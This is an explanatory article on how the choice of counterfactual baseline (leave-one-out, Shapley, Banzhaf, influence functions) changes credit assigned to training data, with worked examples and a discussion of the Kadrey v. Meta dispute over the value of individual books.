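# How the choice of counterfactual baseline decides credit and blame in AI alignment methods

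## What a counterfactual baseline is

A counterfactual baseline is the alternative situation with which people compare the actual one when they assign credit or blame. Suppose a diagnostic model's training set includes a hospital's patient records. The hospital's credit is the difference between the model's accuracy and what its accuracy would have been otherwise. Similarly, if a household robot knocks over a vase, the blame is the difference between the room's current state and the state it would have been in otherwise. Both comparisons require specifying what "otherwise" means, and there are usually several options. The model could have been trained without the hospital's records or with another hospital's instead, and the robot could have stood still or been replaced by a person doing the same job.

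The idea is much older than machine learning. The philosopher David Lewis wrote that the difference a cause makes must be "a difference from what would have happened without it". His 1973 theory is the starting point of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). Lawyers use a simpler version, the but-for test, under which something is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Antony Honoré, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, says the test is a simple and often reliable way to rule a cause out.

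Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, use the same comparison to value training data, explain single predictions, and find out what a part of a language model does. They also use it to penalise an AI agent's side effects, measure harm, and divide responsibility among several causes or agents.

### What to remove, what to put in its place, what to hold fixed

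Anyone who sets up such a comparison has to decide what to remove, what to put in its place, and what else to hold fixed.

When two things do the same work, it is less obvious which to remove. If either of two lamps is enough to light a room, the room stays lit when one is removed and goes dark only when both are. Whether a lamp made a difference therefore depends on whether we treat one lamp or both as the unit to remove, and no fact about the lamps determines that choice.

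An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why the choice of replacement matters. A woman who is allergic to coconut steals a coconut cake, eats it, and falls ill. She would have stayed well if she had left the shop without the cake, but she would have been just as ill if she had bought it. Whether the theft caused her illness therefore depends on what replaces the theft. Jonathan Schaffer and some other philosophers conclude that causal claims include an implicit "rather than". On their view, stealing the cake rather than leaving without it made her ill, but stealing it rather than buying it did not. Lewis preferred to remove the event and put nothing in its place, but that is also a choice, and it often isn't possible. For example, someone who cuts a patch out of a photograph must fill the gap with other pixels before a model can process the image.

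The choice of what to hold fixed matters most when there is a backup cause. In another standard example, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, and Billy's passes through the same spot a moment later. If we remove Suzy's throw and let everything else run its course, Billy's rock breaks the bottle instead, so her throw made no difference. If we remove her throw but hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock hits nothing, the bottle survives, and her throw counts as the cause. Joseph Halpern, Judea Pearl and others use roughly this method to recover the ordinary judgment that Suzy's throw broke the bottle. The method requires a rather strange comparison, in which Billy throws, nothing is in the way, and his rock still doesn't hit.

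Machine-learning researchers face the same decisions under other names. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) found that 26 existing methods for explaining models all work by removing features from the input. The methods differ in how they remove a feature (such as overwriting it with zeros or averaging over values it might have had), which behaviour of the model they measure, and how they summarize the effect across different sets of remaining features. These options can be combined freely, and Covert and colleagues used them to build more than 60 new methods.

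The behaviour being measured is separate from the baseline, but it must be the same on both sides of the subtraction, and measuring a different behaviour changes the result. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) give the example of a patient's record whose value should change when the task changes from predicting whether someone will get heart disease to predicting at what age.

### From situations to numbers

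Let N be the set of all items that might deserve credit, whether datasets, features or agents, and let n be the number of items in N. The value function v(S) gives the value of the outcome when only the items in a subset S are present. For training data, v(S) is commonly the accuracy a model reaches after training on S alone (Wang and Jia, 2022, *Data Banzhaf*). Defining v requires choosing what replaces the absent items, since we can't calculate the value of one feature by itself without deciding what fills the places of the others. We must still choose which sets to compare.

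The marginal contribution of item i to a set S is the change in value when i joins it:

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

In a set of n items, each item has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for each possible set of the others. All of them are legitimate comparisons, and reducing them to a single score requires some method.

The leave-one-out value counts only what item i adds when every other item is present, v(N) − v(N without i). The but-for test is the same calculation for an outcome that either happens or doesn't. The opposite extreme counts only what the item adds to the empty set ∅, v({i}) − v(∅).

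The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, averages over everything in between as well. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, defined it through a thought experiment. Line up the players in a random order, with every order equally likely, let them join one at a time, and record how much the value rises when player i arrives. The expected rise is i's Shapley value. Written out, with φᵢ for the value of item i and the sum running over every set S that leaves i out, it is

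φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The factor in the first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The members of S can be arranged in |S|! ways and those after i in (n − |S| − 1)! ways, out of n! orders in all. *OpenDataVal* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent formula, which averages i's marginal contributions over all sets of a given size, then averages those results over the sizes. Each set size therefore carries equal weight, whether the sets are nearly empty or nearly full.

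### A worked example: two duplicates and an original

Suppose there are three datasets, A, A' and B. A and A' are exact duplicates, worth 10 whether a developer has one or both, and B always adds 3. So v is 10 for A, for A' and for the pair, 3 for B alone, and 13 for any set that contains B and at least one of the duplicates.

Leave-one-out goes quickly. Without A, the developer still has A' and B, worth 13, so A's value is 13 − 13 = 0, and so is that of A'. Without B the total falls to 10, so B's value is 3. The Shapley value takes all six orders:

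| Order of arrival | A adds | A' adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A', B | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| A, B, A' | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| A', A, B | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| A', B, A | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| B, A, A' | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A', A | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Whichever duplicate arrives first collects the 10, and each arrives first half the time. Side by side, the three scores look like this:

| Score | A | A' | B | Sum |
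|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out value | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| Value alone | 10 | 10 | 3 | 23 |

B is the most valuable of the three datasets by leave-one-out but the least valuable by the other two scores. The Shapley shares add up to 13, the value of the whole collection. The leave-one-out values add up to only 3 because they omit the 10 that the duplicates contribute jointly, which is lost only when both are removed. The values of the datasets alone add up to 23 because they count that 10 twice.

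Other researchers have found both parts of this result. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that leave-one-out scores fall to zero for cloned agents, because when one is removed, its clone still covers the same work. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that the Shapley value splits credit equally among duplicate solutions in language-model training.

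A drawback of the equal split is that adding copies of A can move it behind B, even though A's content hasn't changed. With m copies, each gets 10/m. Three copies get 3.33 each, still ahead of B, but four get 2.5 each and fall behind.

Leave-one-out does not always give the lowest score. If two datasets are useless apart but worth 10 together, each has a leave-one-out value of 10, a value alone of 0 and a Shapley value of 5. The leave-one-out values then sum to 20, which is more than the 10 the datasets are worth together.

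### The axioms, and how much they settle

The usual argument for the Shapley value is that it alone satisfies four conditions for every possible v.

- Symmetry: two items that make equal marginal contributions to every set get equal credit.
- Null player: an item that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the outcome is the sum of two separate outcomes, an item's credit is the sum of its credits for each.
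- Efficiency: the credits add up to the value of the whole collection, less whatever the empty set was worth.

Efficiency rules out most alternatives to the Shapley value. Covert and colleagues note that leave-one-out and the value alone satisfy the other three conditions, as do further weighted averages of marginal contributions. Ghorbani and Zou wrongly wrote that leave-one-out fails their three conditions for fair valuation (null player, symmetry and additivity), and that any score meeting them must be the Shapley value up to a constant factor. The duplicates are a counterexample. Leave-one-out meets all three conditions, but its scores of 0, 0, 3 are not a constant multiple of the Shapley values 5, 5, 3.

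The case for Shapley over leave-one-out depends on whether credits should add up to the total. They should if they are payments from a fixed pot, but for other uses this is less clear. Wang and Jia relay the objection that a model's accuracy is not money, and that a search for bad data needs only the ranking, which doesn't change when every score is multiplied by the same positive number. The objection is fair, but the scores rank the three datasets differently, so the choice of score matters even if credits need not add up.

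Leave-one-out is sometimes the right quantity. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (You, 2026) considers an operator who wants to retire models that others can replace, and shows that a model can have a positive Shapley value even if a mixture of its peers reproduces its behaviour exactly. The Shapley value divides rewards, so it doesn't identify which models can be removed without loss. Leave-one-out does, but only for one removal at a time. In the example, A and A' each have a leave-one-out score of zero, but an operator who removed both would lose 10.

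Shapley had seen the same tension in a market for gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and odd gloves are worthless. One trader has a left glove, and two others have a right glove each. Either right glove is dispensable, so its leave-one-out value is zero, which is also its price under pure competition. The Shapley value is about 17 cents for each right glove and 67 cents for the left. Shapley defended the 17 cents by arguing that the right-glove traders could agree to hold gloves back and raise the price, and that the value includes some credit for this bargaining power. Whether a similar argument applies to a dataset depends on whether its owner can withhold it.

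### When two verdicts are opposite

Two baselines often give different numbers but similar verdicts. A is worth 5 by one score and 10 by another, and it deserves credit on both. The verdicts are opposite when one baseline gives zero where the other gives a positive amount, when the ranking of two items reverses, when the sign reverses so that credit turns into blame, or when a person or system acting on the numbers would choose a different action.

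For A and A', one baseline gives zero and the other gives a positive amount, and switching baselines reverses their ranking against B. The sign can also reverse, but only when items interfere with each other. Suppose C is worth 4 alone, D is worth 6 alone, and the two together are worth only 5. C's leave-one-out value is 5 − 6 = −1, so someone cleaning the data would remove it. Its Shapley value is the average of 4 (its value alone) and −1 (its value when added to D), which is 1.5, so C would be rewarded.

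The choice of action is reversed in *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026), which studies a creator who can reach the same result by different routes. In a software version of the construction, a programmer can write a feature from scratch, badly, for a value of 0.01, or use an existing library for a value of 1, all of it due to the library's author. The paper proves that the four axioms, extended to cover alternative routes, force credit to depend only on the route actually taken. (A modeller could still build alternatives into v itself.) The programmer then gets 0.01 in credit for the bad version and none for the good one, and so writes the bad one.

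They also give a rule that does not satisfy additivity. It splits the value of the chosen route equally among everyone who would have mattered on any route. Under this rule, the programmer gets 0.005 for working from scratch and 0.5 for using the library, so the programmer uses the library. This is the right incentive, but it gives the programmer half the credit for the library's work despite adding nothing to it.

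## Training data: removing one example or averaging over subsets

To find a training example's leave-one-out value, a developer retrains the model without that example and compares the old and new models on test data. Retraining once for every example is infeasible for large language models, so most methods in use approximate either leave-one-out values or an example's average effect across many smaller training sets.

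### Estimating a removal without retraining

Influence functions, a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang applied to machine learning in 2017, estimate the effect of a removal from the finished model alone. Training stops at the parameters that make the average loss, a measure of error, as small as possible. If one example counts for slightly less, that minimum moves. How far it moves depends on the example's gradient (how its loss changes as each parameter changes) and on the Hessian H, a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of a test example gives the predicted change in the test loss. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, write the score as

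g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

The score divided by the number of training examples is the predicted rise in test loss from removing the example. A positive score means the example helped.

The influence estimate becomes less accurate as more data is removed, because it extrapolates linearly from the effect of a tiny change in the data's weight. Suppose a model's only parameter is the average of ten measurements, the average is 5, and one measurement is 14. Removing that measurement changes the average by −1, to 4, and the influence estimate of the change is (5 − 14)/10, or −0.9. If two of the ten are 14 and the average is still 5, removing both changes it by −2.25, but the estimate is −1.8.

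The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so for large models researchers have to approximate it and compress the gradients. Li and colleagues did this for a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. These techniques reduce the computation needed for influence scores without changing the baseline. The scores still estimate leave-one-out values, so if an example's true leave-one-out value is zero, a perfect estimate is also zero.

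### Averaging over random orders

Data Shapley is the Shapley value with training examples as the players and the model's test performance as the value function. An exact calculation would need a model for every subset, which is already more than a million models for 20 examples. Ghorbani and Zou estimate it by sampling instead:

1. Put the training examples in a random order.
2. Add them one at a time, retrain after each addition, and credit each example with the change in performance on its arrival.
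3. Once performance is within a chosen tolerance of what the full training set achieves, stop training and credit all later arrivals with zero.
4. Repeat with new orders and average the credits.

The shortcut in step 3 works because adding an example to a large training set usually changes little. It skips the comparisons most like leave-one-out, in which nearly all the other examples are already present. Most of an example's Shapley value therefore comes from its effect on small sets.

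Even with this shortcut, Wu, Sun and colleagues could handle only about a thousand examples, and only with simple models, in *Scalability vs. Utility* (2019). They recommended replacing the original model with a simpler stand-in when valuing the data. This stand-in, the nearest-neighbour classifier, labels a new case by a vote among the K training examples most similar to it. For this classifier, an exact formula gives all the Shapley values in little more time than it takes to sort the examples.

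The nearest-neighbour classifier also makes the two baselines easy to compare. Suppose K is 1 and there are three training examples. The two nearest to a test case have the right label and the farthest has the wrong one. Removing any one example leaves the prediction correct, because at least one of the two nearest remains, so all three leave-one-out values are zero. The Shapley values, from nearest to farthest, are ½, ½ and 0. If only the nearest example had the right label, no other example could replace it, and both methods would give it 1 and the others 0.

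Wu and colleagues proved that, for nearest-neighbour classifiers and under a mild condition, the Shapley value ranks any two examples with different scores by their expected benefit to a random dataset. Leave-one-out does so only for examples among the K nearest. The Shapley value therefore has an advantage for someone who doesn't yet know what other data the example will join. But a random dataset is itself a choice of baseline, and it resembles the sets over which the Shapley value averages.

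### The 2019 tests

In early experiments supporting Data Shapley, Ghorbani and Zou trained a different model on each of three datasets containing mislabelled examples, then inspected the examples from least to most valuable. Ranking by Shapley value found the mislabelled examples soonest on all three datasets. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, but for the other two models it was about as slow as inspecting examples at random.

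Ghorbani and Zou also used records from UK Biobank, a large medical database, to predict who would later develop cancer. The training set for each cancer had 1,000 patients, half of whom went on to get the disease. The models made correct predictions for 68.7% of new patients for breast cancer and 56.4% for skin cancer. Predictions got worse when they removed patients starting with the highest Shapley values, and better when they started with the lowest. They then trained a second model to predict a patient's Shapley value and used it to choose new patients from a pool of 2,000. This improved the cancer predictions faster than choosing patients at random or by leave-one-out.

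The datasets were small and the models were simple. The mislabelling test also suits an average over subsets especially well, because a wrong label does harm in almost any subset. The test gives little evidence about how well averaging works when every training example is good but many overlap.

### Groups of interchangeable examples

In *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, Bai and Zhi (2026) work out the case of overlapping data exactly. They assume that the training examples fall into groups, and that the model can learn everything a group has to offer from any one of its examples. Performance drops by ρ for each group with no example in the training set. An example's marginal contribution is therefore ρ if no other member of its group is present, and 0 otherwise.

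If every group has at least two members, removing any single example leaves at least one member of its group, so nothing is lost. Every leave-one-out value in the training set is therefore 0, however much the data is worth as a whole.

The Shapley value splits the group's worth, ρ, equally among its m members, as it did for the duplicates A and A'. Each member comes first among them in a random ordering with probability 1/m, so its value is ρ/m.

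Bai and Zhi then considered a developer who can keep only k examples and keeps those with the highest scores. If the groups are equal in size and worth, all examples get the same score under either method, so choosing by score is the same as choosing at random. With r groups and a large pool, k random draws cover r × (1 − (1 − 1/r)ᵏ) groups on average, or about 6.5 groups when r and k are both ten. A developer who picks examples one at a time, always taking the one that adds most to those already chosen, covers all ten.

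Their simulation with ten classes came close to these figures. Ten examples chosen one at a time covered 9.7 classes on average, and the ten with the highest Shapley values covered 6.0. Models trained on the examples chosen one at a time had an accuracy of 0.895, compared with 0.615 for Shapley, 0.601 for a random choice and 0.263 for leave-one-out. With 50 examples, the difference between the first two methods nearly vanished, with accuracies of 0.942 for choosing one at a time and 0.924 for Shapley.

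The pattern was similar on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ten photographs chosen by a nearest-neighbour version of the Shapley value covered 5.3 classes, compared with 6.3 for ten chosen at random. Using the same scores to pick the top photograph from each class instead raised accuracy from 0.433 to 0.682.

The result depends on the groups being equal in size. Bai and Zhi give a counterexample with nine groups of one example each and one group of 91, all equally valuable. The nine single examples score highest under both leave-one-out and Shapley, so the top ten under either method cover every group. Real examples are also never perfectly interchangeable. When Bai and Zhi added noise to make the members of a group less alike, the advantage of step-by-step choice shrank to about zero.

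### Other weightings, and the noise in training

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value belong to a family of scores called semivalues. A semivalue takes an item's average marginal contribution to sets of each size, and then averages those results with some choice of weights. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on the largest sets, and the Shapley value weights every size equally. The Banzhaf value, which dates from the 1960s, weights every individual set equally:

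(1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹) × Σ [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Wang and Jia proposed Data Banzhaf for valuing training data. It gives every subset equal weight, and there are far more medium-sized subsets than very small or very large ones, so most of the weight falls on subsets that contain about half the data.

In a group of m interchangeable examples, one member contributes only when the other m − 1 are all absent. In a random subset each of them is absent half the time, so the Banzhaf value is the group's worth divided by 2ᵐ⁻¹, a result that Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber (2026) derive in *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization*. For a group worth 10, each member's value is:

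| Members in the group | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.33 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.02 |

Wang and Jia prefer the Banzhaf value because of noise in training. Training a neural network involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, so two runs on the same data produce models with different accuracy. A leave-one-out value is the difference between two nearly equal accuracies, and the noise can easily be larger than that difference.

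To measure the problem, they valued 20 CIFAR-10 images in five runs that differed only in these random choices. They then compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf, so on this test Shapley rankings were barely more repeatable than leave-one-out ones.

They also proved that, of all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest errors in measured performance before two examples with clearly different values can swap ranks. An error does the most damage when it affects a heavily weighted subset, and the Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally. The proof covers the worst possible error, which ordinary training noise may not resemble.

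The Banzhaf value is easier to estimate because every trained model can be used to estimate the value of every example. A developer trains models on random subsets of the data. The estimated value of an example is the average performance of the models trained with it minus the average performance of those trained without it.

A repeatable ranking can still be wrong. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets, then flagged as suspect the 10% of examples with the lowest values under each method. Data Banzhaf detected the flipped labels best on six datasets and Data Shapley on three. Leave-one-out scored between 0.07 and 0.17, where 1 is perfect and random flagging would score about 0.10. This matches the weak results for leave-one-out in 2019.

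Noise and redundancy both make leave-one-out values hard to use, but averaging over more training runs removes only the noise. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, a 2025 paper on influence functions, defines an example's true value as its average leave-one-out value over many training runs, and notes that a stable average may take an extremely large number of them. Even with unlimited runs, a perfectly duplicated example would still average zero.

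### Choosing data by score

Many researchers have used Shapley values to choose training data, scoring every example and keeping those with the highest scores, but this can go wrong. Suppose four training examples form two pairs of duplicates, and each pair adds a value of 1 whether one or both copies are kept. Every example then has a Shapley value of ½, whichever examples are paired. If only two can be kept, keeping examples 1 and 3 is a good choice when 1 and 2 are duplicates, but the worst choice when 1 and 3 are. No rule that uses only the scores can choose well in both cases.

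Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) make the point in general in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* A value function on n examples assigns a number to each of the 2ⁿ subsets, and the Shapley value reduces these to n scores, so many different value functions share the same scores. Adding up the scores is also a problem because it counts the second of two duplicates as fully as the first. A buyer who could afford two of the datasets A, A' and B and chose by Shapley value would buy both duplicates, A and A'.

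In their experiments on data without added errors, choosing training examples by Shapley value was sometimes worse than choosing at random. It did better on datasets of uneven quality, and improved as they added more wrong labels. This pattern reconciles the disappointing results with those of 2019, because the Shapley value works well for separating harmful examples from useful ones but poorly for identifying which useful ones repeat each other.

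Their remedy, NASH, computes a separate Shapley value for each test question and applies diminishing returns to each question's total. Suppose two training examples each score 0.5 on one test question and 0 on another, while a third scores 0 on the first question and 0.4 on the second. If the scores are simply added, the first two are the best pair, with 1.0 against 0.9 for a pair that includes the third. If a total of x on a question counts as 1 − e⁻²ˣ, the first two get 0.86 and a pair that includes the third gets 1.18. NASH selects examples one at a time using this kind of measure. In the main experiments, which went up to fine-tuning a language model with seven billion parameters, it beat Data Shapley and random choice at every selection size. It also adds little computation, since the test results needed for the overall Shapley values already include the results for each question.

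Deleting the lowest-scoring examples can fail in a different way. Brajovic and colleagues describe eight training points in clusters of three, two, two and one, with each cluster equally valuable. Deleting four points loses nothing as long as one remains in every cluster. But the points in the largest cluster have the lowest Shapley values, so deleting the lowest-valued points first causes a loss at the third deletion, which removes the last point in that cluster. Leave-one-out values are no better for choosing what to delete, because seven of the eight are zero.

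They found something similar on CIFAR-10. Deleting images by Banzhaf value beat random deletion until about half the images were gone. After that, values estimated from 10,000 trained models did much worse than random deletion, while values estimated from 1,000 models still did slightly better. More careful estimation made the choice worse, so the problem is probably the use of fixed scores rather than the estimates. Like Tian and colleagues, they propose keeping a separate score for each test case and limiting how much credit any one case can add.

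### Attribution for large language models

In research on large language models, most scores for training examples are influence functions or relatives of them, which estimate the effect of removing one example, but the tests of these scores usually remove many. Single removals are too noisy to test, as the 2025 paper on influence functions explains, and take too much compute, according to *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (2026).

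One common test retrains the model on random subsets of the data and checks whether the summed attribution scores of the examples in each subset predict how the model behaves. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) used 100 random halves of the training set, including for a language model trained on about 230,000 passages from Wikipedia. This test can barely detect redundancy. If ten documents state the same fact, a random half leaves out all ten about once in a thousand times, so a test with 100 halves will most likely never measure how the model behaves without them.

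Other tests remove the examples that a method ranks highest. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) took four generated passages, removed the 20, 50 or 100 training examples with the most influence on each, and retrained the model. Such a test can detect a redundant group only if the method ranks the group's members near the top.

Attribution methods can miss most of the documents a model learned a fact from when many documents contain that fact, as Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*. They taught a language model invented facts, so that they knew which documents it had learned each fact from, and varied the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50. They then measured the share of a fact's documents that appeared at the top of each method's ranking. For TRAK, a widely used relative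 of influence functions, the share fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 as the number of documents rose. For EK-FAC, another such method, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45. A simple keyword search did well across the whole range.

Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the way these methods calculate gradients. The usual training loss multiplies a word's gradient by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to that word. Once the model has learned a fact well, p is close to 1 and the gradient is close to 0. Averaging over all the words in a document then dilutes what is left. They switched to a loss without this factor and counted only the ten highest-scoring words in each document. Across six methods, the share of documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

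The low scores may also be correct estimates of the leave-one-out value. When 50 documents teach the same fact, removing any one of them probably changes very little, so its score should be near zero. The test instead measures whether a method can find the documents that state a fact. But the new loss also helped when Yu and colleagues removed the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retrained the model. Factual accuracy fell by 40% with the new loss, compared with 8% with the original scores. The corrected scores are therefore better for finding documents that matter as a group, even if none of them matters much alone.

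*DATE-LM* (2025) is a benchmark that measures how useful data attribution methods are for choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and tracing facts. A method that does well on it has proved useful for those jobs, but it may not predict what would happen if a particular document were missing from the training data.

### Deletion, payment and selection

Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting a single training example, so it is the right comparison when one person asks a developer to remove their record. To measure the effect of deleting a batch, the developer has to remove the whole batch at once and retrain.

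The Shapley value is better suited to payment because its shares add up to the total. Its credit for redundant items, which You counts against it when the aim is to retire models, is easier to defend in a payment scheme. If two sellers offer the same dataset and the buyer needs only one copy, leave-one-out would pay neither seller, whereas under the Shapley value they would split the price of one copy.

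The split rewards copying. If the dataset is worth 10 and one of the two sellers lists a second copy under another name, that seller's income rises from 5 to 6.67. Under the Banzhaf value it would stay at 5, but the two sellers together would receive only 7.5.

Naggita and LaChance (2025), in *A case for data valuation transparency via DValCards*, raise a more basic objection to pricing data this way. They removed some entries from nine datasets, filled the gaps by 12 standard methods, and recalculated the values each time. The ranking of the examples depended on the filling method for all three kinds of value they tested: leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf. For one pair of methods, the agreement between the two Shapley rankings was only 0.32, where 1 means the same order. In a dataset where 91% of the examples belonged to one class, the rarer class had lower Shapley values. A seller's income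 would therefore depend on the buyer's routine technical choices, and sellers of data about uncommon cases might be underpaid. Naggita and LaChance conclude that these values are unsuitable for setting prices. A contract that used them would at least have to fix such choices in advance.

When selecting training data, an example's value depends on how much it adds to the data already chosen, so it changes with every choice. Kumar and Singh (2026), in *The Data Differentiator Framework (DDF)*, give a simple case from the credit-reporting company Equifax. They compared five possible additions to a fraud-detection model, using a public dataset and hypothetical prices. The model's existing data was present in every comparison, so an addition that only repeated it was worth nothing under either leave-one-out or the exact Shapley value. The same addition scored highest under both methods, with gains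 of 0.0027 and 0.0028 respectively on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other four scored close to zero.

The two methods agreed because only one of the additions helped much. If the list had also included a copy of the best addition, leave-one-out would have given both copies values near zero, and the Shapley value would have split the gain between them. To learn that exactly one copy was worth buying, the company would have had to buy one and recalculate the values.

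## One book or all books: the Kadrey v. Meta dispute

The choice between removing one item and removing a whole group became a legal argument in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case filed in a California federal court in July 2023. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman and the novelist Junot Díaz, sued Meta for copying their books to train Llama, its family of language models. Meta had downloaded the books from shadow libraries, which give away copyrighted works without permission. Meta claimed fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent.

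The writers suing Meta and the company argued over whether it had deprived them of licence fees. Meta said that a single book adds so little to a language model that nobody would pay for it. The writers answered with evidence of how badly Meta had wanted books. Both could be right, because Meta was describing the loss of one book and the writers were describing the loss of all of them.

### The 0.06% figure

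Vanity Fair reported in April 2025 that an expert witness for Meta had found that a single book used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, changed the model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%. The expert called this "a meaningless change no different from noise". The figure probably comes from a declaration by Dr. Ungar, one of Meta's experts. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) cites that declaration for the claim that any individual book makes a negligible contribution. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not mention the figure in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025).

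The figure is in effect a leave-one-out value, with benchmark scores as the outcome and the rest of the training data held fixed. How informative it is depends on the size of the model, the length of training and the choice of benchmarks, and even more on how much the scores vary between training runs on identical data.

A result that looks like noise shows only that the book's effect, if any, is too small for the test to detect. Effects that small can still add up. If 100,000 books each improved performance by 0.0001%, which is 1/600 of the reported limit, and their effects simply added, the total improvement would be 10%.

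### Meta's tests of book collections

In its internal tests, Meta added whole collections of books. dev.ua (2025), a Ukrainian technology site relaying a Business Insider report, gives some of the results. On BoolQ, a benchmark of yes/no questions, Llama did 4.5% better after Meta added a mix of fiction and books about science and technology. With fiction alone, the gain was 6%. On another benchmark, SIQA, the gain was 5.5%.

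The narrower addition gave the larger gain on BoolQ, which is odd. If the two tests differed only in the science and technology books, then either those books slightly lowered the score when added to the fiction, or the 1.5-point gap is within the noise. If it is noise, the gains are also less certain than they look. The gains are also not directly comparable with the 0.06% figure, since the models and benchmarks may have differed.

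Still, Meta acted as though books were valuable. Chhabria wrote that books make "especially valuable training data" because they are long, consistent and usually well written, which helps a model work with more text at once. One Meta employee called books the best resource the team could think of. Meta's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

In October 2022 Meta downloaded Library Genesis (LibGen), a shadow library, to find out whether its books were useful for training. If they were, Meta planned to license them or similar works. But negotiations with publishers went badly, and in spring 2023, after the question had reached chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the LibGen copies. It gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen already held most of the works that certain publishers could offer.

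*Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply and Opposition to Meta Summary Judgment* (2025) gives a less flattering account. It quotes an internal message warning that if Meta licensed even one book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy". It also describes a later "gap approach", in which Meta would license only material missing from Anna's Archive, a larger compilation of shadow libraries. This amounts to buying by leave-one-out value, with the pirated collection as the baseline. By this reasoning, a licence for a book Meta already had was worth nothing because it would add nothing to the model.

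### How near-worthless books can be valuable together

Books that overlap have leave-one-out values close to zero, much like the duplicates A and A'. Suppose that a collection of k books raises a model's score by this many points:

10 × k / (k + 100)

The first book adds about 0.1 points, and each later book adds less than the one before it. A collection of 900 books adds 9 points in total. If the developer then removes some of the 900, the losses are:

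| Books removed | Points lost | Points lost per book removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 0.0011 |
| 450 | 0.82 | 0.0018 |
| 810 | 4.26 | 0.0053 |
| 900 | 9.00 | 0.0100 |

The 900 leave-one-out values add up to only 0.9 points, a tenth of the collection's 9-point value. The Shapley value gives each book an equal share of the 9 points, or 0.01. Even that is far too small to detect if scores vary by 0.06 points from run to run. Removing 50 books at once would lower the score by only about 0.05 points, which is still less than that variation.

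Meta could therefore have been right about every individual book and still have had good reason to consider spending $100 million on books in general.

One book can also matter a lot if we measure a different outcome. Jia and Nagaraj's *Cloze Encounters* (2025) tested leading models on books that were and weren't in Books3, a pirated collection that Meta had used for training. The models had to fill in a missing name in a passage from the book. According to the law professor Matthew Sag, in *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the paper reports that access to Books3 raised performance by roughly 21 to 23% in some models. Sag objects that this is a very narrow definition of performance, and it is a narrow measure of how useful a model is in general. But the result makes sense, because few other texts can teach a model the names in a particular novel, while thousands of other novels can teach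 it grammar.

### Whether authors can bargain together

No calculation can determine how large a group to remove. One criticism of the 0.06% figure is that it is relevant only if every author would act alone in a market for training data. If everyone who produced the training data acted together instead, they could claim credit for the model's entire performance. Neither situation is realistic. On this view, the right group size depends on how well data creators can coordinate and bargain. It would then make more sense to value the data of a firm, a group of firms or an economic sector than that of individual books.

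The argument resembles Shapley's defence of the right-glove traders, who have little power individually but could raise the price by jointly withholding their gloves. In the example with 900 books, the developer loses 0.001 points if one author refuses to sell and 9 points if all of them refuse.

Meta's strongest reply is that it would have had to buy each licence separately. Meta told the court that authors, not their publishers, keep the rights to license books like these for AI training. A developer would therefore have to negotiate hundreds of thousands of individual licences, if not millions. If Meta had spread $100 million over a million books, each book would have earned $100, and negotiating a contract can easily cost more than that. The sales would then never happen, however valuable the million books were as a collection.

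Meta added that books are only a small part of what a model needs, and that the problem is worse for blog posts, emails and most other text. It estimated that supplying Llama 3 by agreement would require tens of thousands of deals like the one in the court record and take years or even decades.

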